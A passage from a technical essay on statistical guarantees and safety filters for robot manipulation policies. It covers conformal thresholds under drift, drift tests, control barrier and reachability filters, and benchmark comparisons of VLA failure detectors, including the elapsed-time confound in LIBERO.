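In that experiment, an "unsafe" grasp was one that would fail to pick up the object. To bound the share of collisions that a detector misses at 5%, the designer would need at least 19 recorded collisions. Nobody can collect those from a working packing station, so they would have to come from simulation or from tests with dummies. The proof would then hold only if real collisions resemble the simulated or staged ones.

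The guarantee covers each failure separately, so misses can still come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to a driver who will face one dangerous moment in a lifetime but may matter to a company with many vehicles. They found little clustering in two driving datasets, though they had taken only one sample from each driving scene. A hundred packing arms that share one detector and one supplier of glossy bags could all miss the same failure in the same week.

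### How drift breaks the guarantee

All of these results require exchangeability, which drift violates. Once the warehouse replaces a lamp, the episodes before and after the change are no longer exchangeable.

For example, suppose that the peak scores of successful episodes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A 10% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about 0.53. If the new lamp adds 0.10 to every score, 39% of successful orders will trigger the alarm, which workers would notice. If the lamp instead lowers every score by 0.10, false alarms fall to about 1%, which looks like an improvement, but failures that used to score 0.60 now score 0.50 and no longer trigger the alarm.

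*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates on the peaks of smoothed scores, lists operator behavior, hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons its guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. Policy changes are another reason. Agia requires calibration and test episodes to come from the same closed loop of robot and surroundings, and new policy weights or a new safety gate change that loop. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines robots that update their safety margins, and shows that an update can invalidate the guarantee by changing the scores from which the margins were calculated.

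Some changes don't invalidate the bounds. If the arm starts to fail twice as often but its successes and failures each look as they did before, the bounds on false alarms and misses still hold, because false alarms are counted only among successful episodes and misses only among failed ones. The share of alarms that are genuine will still change.

Recalibration is fairly cheap, since 60 successful orders take half an hour at 30 seconds each. The difficulty is knowing when to do it.

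### A threshold that keeps moving

Adaptive conformal inference avoids the question by adjusting the threshold after every relevant episode. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). A common version for failure detectors, which Jadhav and colleagues use, changes the threshold only after successful episodes:

τ ← τ + η(1[M > τ] − α)

1[M > τ] equals 1 if the alarm sounded and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in ten triggers an alarm.

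The long-run bound takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1. If τ rises above 1, no score can exceed it, so the next step is down. If τ falls below 0, every score exceeds it, and the next step is up. The threshold therefore never leaves an interval of length 1 + η. Adding up the steps over N successes gives

τ(end) − τ(start) = η × (false alarms − αN)

The left side is at most 1 + η in size. Dividing by ηN shows that the observed false-alarm rate differs from α by at most

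(1 + η)/(ηN)

With η = 0.05, the bound is 21/N, or about two percentage points after 1,000 successful orders. After 100 orders it is 21 points, which is too loose to be useful.

The derivation does not assume exchangeability, so the bound holds under any drift. But the bound applies to the running total, so false alarms can still cluster after each change. In the lamp example, the threshold would take about 13 successful orders to adjust for four-fifths of the shift.

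The rule can be applied only if we know which episodes succeeded. If every alarm stops the arm, nobody finds out whether that order would have been packed correctly, so the update lacks the outcome it requires. The threshold should also move only after successful episodes, because otherwise the rule would push the alarm rate over all episodes towards 10%. On a day when 30% of orders fail, a detector that caught every failure would be far above that rate, and the threshold would rise until the detector missed most of them.

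With a constant step size, the threshold never settles even when nothing is drifting, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. It moves after every observation, by at least 0.005 with the numbers above. Steps that shrink over time let it settle but weaken the long-run bound. Gui, Barber and Ma prove that a method can keep its long-run error within about 1/√N on any data and still do as well in stable conditions, in order of magnitude, as an ordinary conformal threshold. A tighter long-run bound makes the method less accurate in stable conditions. Shrinking steps are also a problem for a robot that works for years, because if a lamp is replaced in the second year, the threshold will hardly move in response.

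No threshold rule can fix a bad ranking, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, and so doesn't change the AUROC. If drift gives successes and failures the same distribution of scores, the adaptive rule will still hold false alarms at 10%, but the detector will catch only 10% of failures. Fixing the ranking requires changing how the detector scores, as Jadhav and colleagues do by refitting its last layer.

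### Adding up small p-values

Drift tests check whether the stream of episodes as a whole has changed. Many start by computing a conformal p-value for each new episode. This is the share of all scores, including the new one and the calibration scores, that are at least as high as the new one. If a successful order has a higher peak than all but two of 60 calibration episodes, its p-value is 3/61, or about 0.05. Without drift, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an unusually large number of small ones indicates that something has changed.

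The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running total of this evidence:

S ← max(0, S + 1[p < α] − c)

The total S rises by 1 − c after a small p-value and falls by the allowance c after any other, but never goes below zero. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. With α = 0.1 and c = 0.25, a small p-value adds 0.75 and any other subtracts 0.25.

Suppose the new lamp raises the share of small p-values from 10% to 40%, roughly as in the example above. The total then grows by 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 per successful order on average, so it should reach a limit of 3 after about 3/0.15 = 20 orders. This estimate ignores the floor at zero and the overshoot at the end. Solving the equations for the expected time from each value of S gives 18 orders. Before the drift, the total tends to fall by 0.15 per order, so it can reach 3 only through a chance run of small p-values.

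The allowance matters a great deal. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) describes a monitoring toolkit, SafeContract, whose CUSUM sets the allowance c equal to α. With that setting, the total has no tendency to fall when conditions are stable, so it wanders up to the limit fairly soon.

| Allowance c | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay after the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 123 successful orders | 11 successful orders |
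| 0.25 | about 2,500 successful orders | 18 successful orders |

Detecting a change seven orders later makes the time between false alarms 20 times as long. These figures assume that exactly 10% of p-values are small when nothing has changed. If a warehouse's 60 calibration episodes happened to produce a rate of 15%, it would get a false alarm every 400 orders with c = 0.25. A CUSUM therefore needs a larger calibration set than a simple alarm does.

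The calculation also assumes independent observations, but video frames are far from independent. Glare that looks odd in one frame will look odd in the next. Suppose the CUSUM runs on frames, with c = 0.25 and h = 3, and each moment spans four nearly identical frames. One odd moment then adds 4 × 0.75 = 3, which is enough to set off the alarm. Since one moment in ten is odd even without drift, the average wait for a false alarm falls from 2,500 frames to 40.

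Raising h to 12 restores the wait to 2,500 moments, or about 10,000 frames. The delay after a drift is then 18 moments, or about 70 frames, instead of the 18 frames in the original calculation, because four copies of a frame carry no more information than one. Using one p-value per episode avoids most of this problem, but not all of it, because neighbouring orders may share a tote or a patch of sunlight.

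### Comparing two samples

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a reference sample with a recent one, and it works on images and other data with many dimensions. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is large when x and y are alike. With x and x′ from the reference sample, and y and y′ from the recent one,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both samples come from the same source, an item resembles the other sample as much as its own, and the result is close to zero.

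A simple kernel equals 1 when two chargers have the same packaging and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of chargers in the reference sample came in bags and 40% in the recent sample do. Two chargers from the reference sample match with probability 0.82, two recent ones with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.58. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. For camera images, designers usually run the images through a neural network and use a kernel that decreases smoothly as the distance between the resulting vectors grows.

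To decide whether 0.18 is large, the tester pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them again and recomputes the figure, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real figure is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference. Shuffling is valid only if the items are exchangeable, so correlated frames also undermine this test. A shuffle scatters near-identical frames across both halves, which makes the halves more alike than two separate stretches of video would be even without drift, so the test reports drift where there is none.

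Repeating the test also causes false alarms. A warehouse that tests every morning at the 5% level should expect one about every 20 days. And since the usual smooth kernels can detect any difference if the samples are large enough, the test will eventually flag even minor changes, such as a repainted wall.

*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same statistic to the overlapping parts of successive action chunks and runs extra checks when the accumulated discrepancy passes a threshold. This detects a policy that keeps changing its plan, which can happen with or without drift.

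### Betting against stability

With conformal martingales, a drift test can run every day for as long as the robot works, with a single limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new p-value before seeing it. Without drift, the p-values are evenly spread and the odds are fair, so the gambler can't expect to gain however they bet. A large fortune is evidence of drift because it would be unlikely under fair odds.

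One such bet multiplies the gambler's money by 4 when the p-value is below 0.1 and by 2/3 otherwise. Without drift, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a gambler's fortune ever reaches c times its starting value under fair odds is at most 1/c. An alarm set to sound at 100 times the starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the method in these terms in *WATCH*.

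After the lamp change, with 40% of p-values below 0.1, the logarithm of the fortune grows by 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3), or about 0.31, per successful order. It passes ln 100, about 4.6, after roughly 15 orders. That is about as fast as the CUSUM, with a much stronger guarantee, but the speed depends on the gambler happening to guess the size of the drift correctly and to start betting just as the drift begins. Prinster and colleagues describe a gentler bet, with a multiplier of 1.5 − p, that would take about 49 orders.

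Betting too early is worse, because the first bet shrinks the fortune to less than a billionth of a unit during 100 quiet orders, and it would then need about 70 orders of drift to return to 1. Practical strategies split the money among several bets, including the option of not betting. A CUSUM avoids the problem by never going below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, so it gives up the lifetime guarantee.

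Ville's inequality requires p-values that are independent and evenly spread. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), they meet both conditions in an idealized version of the method that breaks ties at random and adds each new episode to the reference set after testing it. With one fixed calibration set, they don't quite meet them, for the same reason that a single warehouse's false-alarm rate can be 15% instead of 10%.

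The alarm also doesn't show whether a change harms the robot's performance. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) ran a conformal martingale on simulated images of a robot's workspace, scoring each image by its distance from the most similar other image. The martingale's value rose sharply when the table changed color, but a policy may pack just as well on a blue table as on a grey one.

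Prinster and colleagues try to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Their method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, so a mild shift in the mix of cases doesn't cause an alarm. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main test raises an alarm and the second doesn't, the likely cause is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. At the packing station, such a change might come from worn gripper pads, which let the mugs slip even though the images look the same. The method needs outcomes as well as images, and its weights are estimates. Even if the diagnosis is correct, people still have to decide whether to recalibrate, retrain or stop the arm.

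### Keeping a distance with a barrier function

Proofs about motion concern the commands themselves. A control barrier function is a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of danger. (This h has nothing to do with the CUSUM limit.) For the gripper and the worker's hand, a natural choice is

h = d − 0.10

where d is the distance between them in metres. The aim is to keep h from ever falling below zero.

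It would be enough to forbid any decrease in h, but then the gripper could never approach the hand at all. The usual condition allows h to decrease more slowly as it gets smaller:

ḣ ≥ −γh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. To see why this works, multiply h by e^(γt). The rate of change of the product is e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never decreases. Therefore

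h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

If h starts at or above zero, it stays there. The gripper can approach the ten-centimetre line ever more slowly but cannot cross it.

A safety filter based on this condition takes the policy's command u₀ and finds the nearest command u that satisfies it, by minimizing |u − u₀|². Suppose that u is the gripper's velocity and the hand is still. Then h falls at the speed v with which the gripper moves towards the hand, and the condition becomes

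v ≤ γ(d − 0.10)

The nearest allowed command is easy to find. If the proposed velocity is within the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter cuts the speed towards the hand to the limit and keeps the sideways speed. With γ = 2 per second and d = 0.35 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, so a command of 0.8 metres per second towards the hand and 0.3 to the side becomes 0.5 towards the hand and 0.3 to the side.

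If the hand approaches the gripper at speed w, h falls faster, and the limit drops to γ(d − 0.10) − w.

| Distance d | Limit, hand still | Limit, hand approaching at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.2 m/s | retreat at 0.2 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | retreat at 0.4 m/s |

When several constraints apply at once, such as those for two hands and a camera frame, the filter solves a small optimization problem called a quadratic program at every tick. With enough constraints, there may be no command that satisfies them all.

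### What the barrier proof assumes

The proof assumes that the distance d is known, but a robot has to estimate it with a camera or another sensor. With a ten-centimetre margin, an estimate that is five centimetres too large can let the gripper come within five centimetres of the hand. A designer can add the largest expected error to the margin, but this doesn't help if the sensor fails to detect the hand, because the filter then has no constraint to apply.

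The proof also assumes that the arm moves as commanded, which requires a model of its dynamics. Gupta notes this need in AEGIS, a filter of this kind for VLA models. An arm cannot change its speed instantly. A gripper that follows the limit exactly as it approaches a still hand must slow down at a rate of γv. At 1 metre per second, that rate is 2 metres per second squared if γ = 2, and 5 if γ = 5. The packing arm of the previous section, which stops from that speed in 0.4 seconds, can manage only 2.5. With γ = 5, it would cross the line even though every command had satisfied the condition. Worn brakes or a heavy load reduce the braking rate further, so drift can undermine this proof as well.

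Actuator limits can also leave the filter with no allowed command. If a hand 0.35 metres away moves toward the arm at 1.6 metres a second, the filter must make the arm retreat at 1.1 metres a second. An arm with a top speed of 1 metre a second cannot do this, so the guarantee no longer holds. This is one reason the separation distances in the standards, which assume that the person keeps walking, are so much longer.

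Finally, the proof treats time as continuous, while a computer checks the condition at intervals. At 50 checks a second, an arm moving at 1 metre a second travels two centimetres between checks, which a small extra margin can cover. A filter that relied on the policy's own images would go without new information for as long as the policy does, so the filter needs a faster sensor.

Even when every assumption holds, the result covers only the constraint the designer wrote down. If the mug is behind the worker's hand, the nearest safe command may be to stand still, and the arm will wait until the time limit runs out. The filter can also push the arm into positions that no demonstration covered.

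### Filters based on reachability

The barrier condition depends on the choice of γ, and a cautious choice slows the arm well before it has to. Reachability analysis instead finds the states from which the robot can still avoid harm. The designer marks the states that count as failures, such as a gripper within ten centimetres of a hand, and sets limits on what the robot and the person can do. The computer then works backwards to find every state from which the person's worst allowed movement leads to failure whatever the robot does. All other states are safe, provided the robot acts correctly when it reaches the boundary with the unsafe ones.

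An arm that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs v²/5 metres to stop from speed v. At 1 metre a second, that is 0.20 metres, so if the hand is still, the arm can keep its full speed until it is 0.30 metres away. The barrier with γ = 2 starts to slow it at 0.60 metres. A reachability filter typically doesn't change the policy's actions until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, and then takes over with the best escape action, here full braking. It intervenes less often than the barrier but more abruptly, and because it keeps no braking in reserve, it depends even more on the assumed braking rate.

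The main obstacle is computation. Standard methods divide the range of each state variable into a grid. A seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven speeds, so a grid with 50 points for each would have about 6 × 10²³ points in total. Designers therefore simplify the problem, often by modelling the arm as a few moving points or handling one constraint at a time, or they train a neural network to approximate the safe set. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, mention one such approach, called latent safety filters, which estimates the safe set directly from camera images and other high-dimensional observations. It can therefore include hazards that are hard to write as a formula, such as a spill. But the guarantee holds only for the exact safe set, so an estimate of it needs testing like any other learned model.

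## Simulation tests of failure detectors

A conformal threshold can limit false alarms for any score, even a random one, so researchers still have to test which scores separate failures from successes. They do most of this work in simulation, where failures cause no physical damage and a program can run the same policy through hundreds of episodes, record the activity inside the network and check automatically whether each task succeeded. Many of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Its LIBERO-10 suite has ten long tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

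### What a detector can measure

The cheapest signal is token uncertainty. If a model outputs an action as m tokens and gave them probabilities p₁, …, p_m, a detector can average their negative logarithms:

u = −(1/m) Σ ln pᵢ

Some detectors take the largest term instead, so that a single low-probability token can raise the score. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.88 and the largest term is 2.30. Others use the entropy, −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every candidate token v. The entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and 4.6 when the model divides it evenly among 100. Flow-matching models have no token probabilities, but *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a substitute and tests it on four such models, including π0.5.

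Feature distance uses the network's internal activity, which a detector reads as a long vector e at each call. The Mahalanobis distance compares e with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the vectors from stored episodes:

d(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

This measures each deviation against the usual variation. A deviation of 2 in a feature that normally varies by 1 counts four times as much as a deviation of 5 in a feature that normally varies by 10. The nearest-neighbour distance averages over the k stored vectors most similar to e, often using the angle between vectors:

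d(e) = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(e, eⱼ))

It works better when the stored episodes form several clusters, because their mean may not resemble any of them. Both distances originally measured unfamiliarity. If the stored episodes include failures, a detector can subtract the distance to the failures from the distance to the successes. The score then rises as the features become more like those of past failures.

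A third signal is the spread among sampled actions. The detector draws K action chunks from the same observation and adds up the variances of all the numbers in them:

v = trace(cov(A₁, …, A_K))

The fourth, statistical temporal action consistency (STAC), compares successive chunks. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced it as half of a monitor called Sentinel. Let a stand for the last H − R commands of a chunk sampled at one call, and b for the first H − R commands of a chunk sampled at the next, so that both cover the same moments. With many samples of each, the score is the maximum mean discrepancy between them:

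STAC = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Suppose k is 1 when two chunks grasp the mug in the same place and 0 otherwise. If half the samples grasp the handle and half grasp the rim at both calls, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If 80% grasp the handle at the first call and only 20% at the second, it is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72. The spread of the samples would be high in the first case even though both grasps are good, whereas STAC rises only when the proportion of samples choosing each grasp changes between calls. STAC is based on the hypothesis that large changes precede failure.

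The last signal comes from a trained probe, a small classifier that learns from labeled episodes which internal features go with failure. In its simplest form it computes

s = σ(w·e + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. Most probes need recorded failures. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) avoids this by training on successful episodes alone to estimate how far the task has advanced.

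### SAFE's comparison

*SAFE* tested all of these signals on the same episodes, and its own method is a probe. It takes the feature vector from the network's final layer, just before the model converts it into tokens or a velocity. One version, SAFE-MLP, feeds each vector to a two-layer network g with 256 hidden units and keeps a running total:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

For an episode with label y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the training loss is

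L = y Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − y) Σₜ sₜ

The total can't exceed t, so minimizing L pushes every output towards 1 in failed episodes and towards 0 in successful ones. SAFE-LSTM instead uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between calls. It outputs a probability of failure and trains with the cross-entropy loss, −Σₜ [y ln sₜ + (1 − y) ln(1 − sₜ)]. Either version trains in about a minute and adds less than a millisecond per call. Drawing ten chunks to compute the spread or STAC made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST, its token-based relative, 2.2 times slower.

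The simulated episodes came from OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, and from a reimplementation of π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates two real robot set-ups. The researchers randomly held out three of the ten LIBERO tasks, or one of the four tasks for each SimplerEnv robot, from the detector's training. They repeated this three times with different splits.

| Detector | Average AUROC, seen tasks | Average AUROC, unseen tasks |
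|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Nearest neighbour (cosine) | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| STAC with one sample per call | 0.742 | 0.737 |
| Spread among ten samples | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| STAC with ten samples per call | 0.635 | 0.651 |
| Token uncertainty, four versions | 0.48–0.56 | 0.54–0.62 |

Token-uncertainty methods detect failures little better than guessing. Their averages cover only OpenVLA and π0-FAST, but SAFE-MLP averages 0.770 on unseen tasks with those same two models, so the choice of models does not explain the gap. The distance methods do well on seen tasks, but their performance drops more on unseen ones.

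SAFE-MLP's lead over the nearest-neighbour method is less certain. Most of it comes from SimplerEnv, where SAFE-MLP scored 0.848 on unseen tasks and the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.713. Across the three LIBERO comparisons, their averages are 0.757 and 0.748. STAC had the best score on unseen tasks for π0-FAST, and the best score for π0 came from the spread of the gripper commands. Scores varied a lot between splits, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.12 for SAFE-MLP, so I would not put much weight on the exact order of the leading methods.

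The real-robot test was harder. The researchers ran π0-FAST on a Franka arm and collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, three of which they kept for testing. SAFE-MLP scored 0.868 on seen tasks but only 0.642 on unseen ones, where the best distance method scored 0.603. One-sample STAC scored 0.380, worse than guessing. In the LIBERO episodes of π0-FAST, failures from different tasks clustered in one region of the feature space, but on the real arm they were mixed in with the successes. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the real tasks, whose failures had less in common. In a warehouse that keeps adding products, SAFE-MLP would probably score closer to 0.64 than to 0.87.

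False alarms were also harder to control on new tasks. When the researchers applied thresholds calibrated on seen tasks to unseen ones, the false-alarm rate stayed near its target in two of the five combinations of model and benchmark and exceeded it in the other three.

In one set of LIBERO episodes, SAFE-MLP had flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first time step. The arm has hardly moved by then, so these alarms can't be responses to mistakes such as letting a mug slip. The probe may instead have recognized tasks or starting layouts that the policy often gets wrong. That helps in deciding which instructions to give the robot, but is less useful for telling which of two attempts at the same instruction is going badly. To exclude this effect, Jadhav and colleagues compare failures only with successes on the same task.

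### Finding the moment of failure

*SAFE* applies an episode's label to every step. If the arm carries a mug correctly for 20 seconds and then drops it, *SAFE* treats all 20 seconds as failure during training. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector to find the part that went wrong, using the same whole-episode labels.

They start from the assumption that a failed episode contains at least one step that looks worse than the worst step of a successful episode. The first part of their loss compares the two peaks:

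L₁ = max(0, m − peak score of the failed episode + peak score of the successful episode)

With a margin m of 1, a failed episode that peaks at 0.9 and a successful one that peaks at 0.3 give a loss of 0.4. Training reduces the loss by moving the peaks apart, wherever in the episodes they occur. The second part takes the sharpest rise in a failed episode's score as the estimated onset of the failure, and encourages a higher average after that point than before it:

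L₂ = max(0, m′ − average score after onset + average score before onset)

The detector is a small recurrent network much like SAFE-LSTM. It trains with L₁ alone for the first 50 epochs, because the estimated onset means little until the detector has begun to learn useful scores.

Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results on unseen tasks:

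| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | Nearest neighbour (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.639 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.623 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.704 |
| π0.5, real arm, cube tasks | 0.914 | 0.797 | 0.658 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | 0.972 | 0.878 | 0.644 |

Hide-and-Seek ranks first in every row, but on VLABench its lead over the nearest-neighbour method is well within the variation between runs. Each real-arm figure averages three splits of a group of four tasks, with 40 episodes of one unseen task in each split. This is a narrower test than *SAFE*'s 13 tasks. The results also average over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which would be too high for most warehouses.

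The training labels seem to matter. When Park and colleagues went back to one label for every step and changed nothing else, balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 fell by about 19 points for both policies. *FailureSpot* (2026) instead has people label 15% of the time steps by hand.

To check the detector's timing, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 watch videos of failed episodes and mark when each failure began. Four researchers reviewed 76 of the videos and agreed with 90.7% of its marks. For OpenVLA, the detector placed the onset 41.7% of the way through the episode on average, compared with 40.1% for GPT-5.2. Similar averages could still hide large errors in individual episodes.

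On unseen OpenVLA tasks, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarms an average of 2% of an episode's length before the marked onset of failure, while SAFE-MLP raised its alarms 27% after it. In a 30-second packing episode, SAFE-MLP would be about eight seconds late, probably because its running total takes time to build up. The gap was smaller with π0, where Hide-and-Seek's alarms came 5% before the onset and SAFE-MLP's came 5% after.

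Park and colleagues also asked a vision-language model at each step whether the robot was failing. On OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 episodes, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.712 and took 2.3 seconds per judgment, compared with 0.843 and a millisecond for Hide-and-Seek.

### Reversals, jerk and speed

A detector can work without access to the network if the robot's movements show that something is wrong. Gupta tested this with SafeContract in 450 simulated episodes, using three small policies. VQ-BeT, which chooses from a fixed set of discrete movements, and Diffusion Policy pushed a T-shaped block to a target on a flat surface. ACT, which outputs chunks of continuous commands, passed a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total.

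Gupta computed several measures for each episode. The reversal rate is the share of all steps and joints at which the commanded movement changes sign. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Velocity violations are commands that exceed a speed limit. The AUROC figures come from 250 of the episodes.

| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
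| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

A policy that keeps changing direction is probably stuck, whatever its design. Jerk predicted failure well only for VQ-BeT, whose discrete choices can make the movement jump. Diffusion Policy tended to fail smoothly, by stalling. Velocity violations predicted little. Diffusion Policy episodes with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed, which Gupta attributes to larger and more confident movements.

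Gupta calls these policies VLA architectures, but all three are small, single-task models that take no language instruction. The tests did not include models like OpenVLA, which generate actions token by token, or flow-matching models like π0. The split between jerky and smooth failures may well carry over to them, since it follows from how each kind of model generates actions, but these results can't be used to set a threshold for π0.7.

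The weak result for velocity also doesn't justify removing a speed limit, because a limit can prevent harm without predicting failure. In the spring model behind the contact limits, doubling an arm's speed doubles the force with which it hits a forearm, whether or not the robot completes its task. Gupta also enforced the limits and found no statistically significant drop in success. However, ACT's success rate fell from 62% to 56%, and 50 episodes per condition were too few to rule out a real loss.

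### Warnings from inside OpenVLA

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 100 episodes in each condition. A black rectangle over part of the camera image cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They recorded the activity of one layer at each step and trained a logistic probe to identify steps shortly before a failure.

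On failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. A rival method, which measured how much the action changed when the image shifted slightly, scored 0.496. These scores measure how well each method ranks individual steps within failed episodes, so they aren't comparable with the whole-episode figures in *SAFE*.

The probe's AUROC of 0.972 is less impressive than it looks. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on the same tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed, so they describe the result as separating steps in hindsight rather than as prediction. They tried three of the network's 32 layers, and 0.972 was the best score; the lowest was 0.801. Steps shortly before a failure are also rare, which AUROC doesn't reflect. The area under the precision-recall curve does, because it depends on the share of flagged steps that really come shortly before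 a failure, and it was only 0.352 out of a possible 1.

The same probe scored 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it. This suggests that the probe had learned more than the look of a black rectangle, but that much of its accuracy depended on the kind of disturbance it was trained on. A third disturbance, a change of color, caused no failures in 100 episodes, so the researchers could not use it to test the probe. This result is odd because there were 43 failures with the unaltered images.

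The researchers then set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on unaltered images. A warning began after two scores in a row above the threshold and lasted three steps. The detector averaged 3.32 warnings per episode with unaltered images, although warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps, or about ten steps in an episode of about 380. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the policy often failed in these episodes too. But a packing arm that stopped at every warning would stop about three times per order, which is too often to be of much use.

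### The clock as a failure detector

Suppose every successful packing order takes between 12 and 20 seconds, and every failed one runs to the 30-second limit. An alarm set to sound at 21 seconds catches every failure and gives no false alarms, so its AUROC is 1, even though it uses no camera. But if a mug hits the floor at five seconds, the alarm comes 16 seconds late.

LIBERO has this flaw because the simulator stops an episode as soon as the task succeeds, while failed episodes run to the time limit. Jadhav and colleagues calculated that on the LIBERO-Spatial suite, a detector using only elapsed time would flag every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successful episodes on the same suite took a median of 13 calls to the policy and failed ones took 28, and the number of calls predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. A detector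 whose output tends to grow over time will therefore perform better on these tests even if it has learned nothing about the task.

The usual remedy is to compare all episodes over the same length of time. *SAFE* cuts every LIBERO episode to the length of the shortest one for that task. Jadhav and colleagues do the same, and the clock's AUROC drops to 0.500. Real detectors' scores can drop too. When *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* used only the first five calls of each episode, four detectors scored between 0.444 and 0.629. Cutting episodes that early hides any failure that begins later. The paper's other remedy is to compare, at each moment, only the episodes that are still running.

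*EgoOddball* (2026) found the same problem in the block-pushing task that Gupta used. Elapsed time alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.971, while FIPER, a detector that combines signs of unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions, reached 0.712. The paper allows detectors to use elapsed time, since a real robot also has a clock, and examines how much the camera adds. A detector should perform better than a time limit, which any warehouse can set for free.

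The confound affects the other results to different degrees. In *SAFE*'s SimplerEnv and Franka tests, every episode of a task lasted equally long, so elapsed time did not reveal the outcome. But successful episodes continued after the task was complete, and a probe could score well by detecting the finished scene. This may explain part of SAFE-MLP's large lead in SimplerEnv.

Park and colleagues count an alarm at any point in a failed episode, so elapsed time may have inflated their LIBERO scores. However, their alarms come around two-fifths of the way through, which is not what a detector that tracked only elapsed time would produce. Gupta computed the reversal rate over whole episodes, so it is unclear how early it would give a warning. Elapsed time may have affected Mahato and Ren's probe the most. When they found no obvious mistake in a failed episode, they took the time limit as the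 moment of failure, so the steps "before failure" were the last steps of the episode. They acknowledge that the probe may partly track progress through the task.

### How many alarms are right

The ten-episode example showed that most alarms can be false when failures are rare. In general, if a share q of episodes fail, and the detector catches a share r of the failures and raises an alarm on a share f of the successes, the share of alarms that are right is

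qr / (qr + (1 − q)f)

Take 1,000 packing orders of which 5% fail. A detector that catches 80% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate flags 40 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 successes, so 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are right. The same detector looks very different at other failure rates:

| Episodes that fail | Failures caught per 1,000 episodes | False alarms per 1,000 episodes | Alarms that are right |
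|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The first row is close to OpenVLA's failure rate on LIBERO-10, where researchers test many of these detectors.

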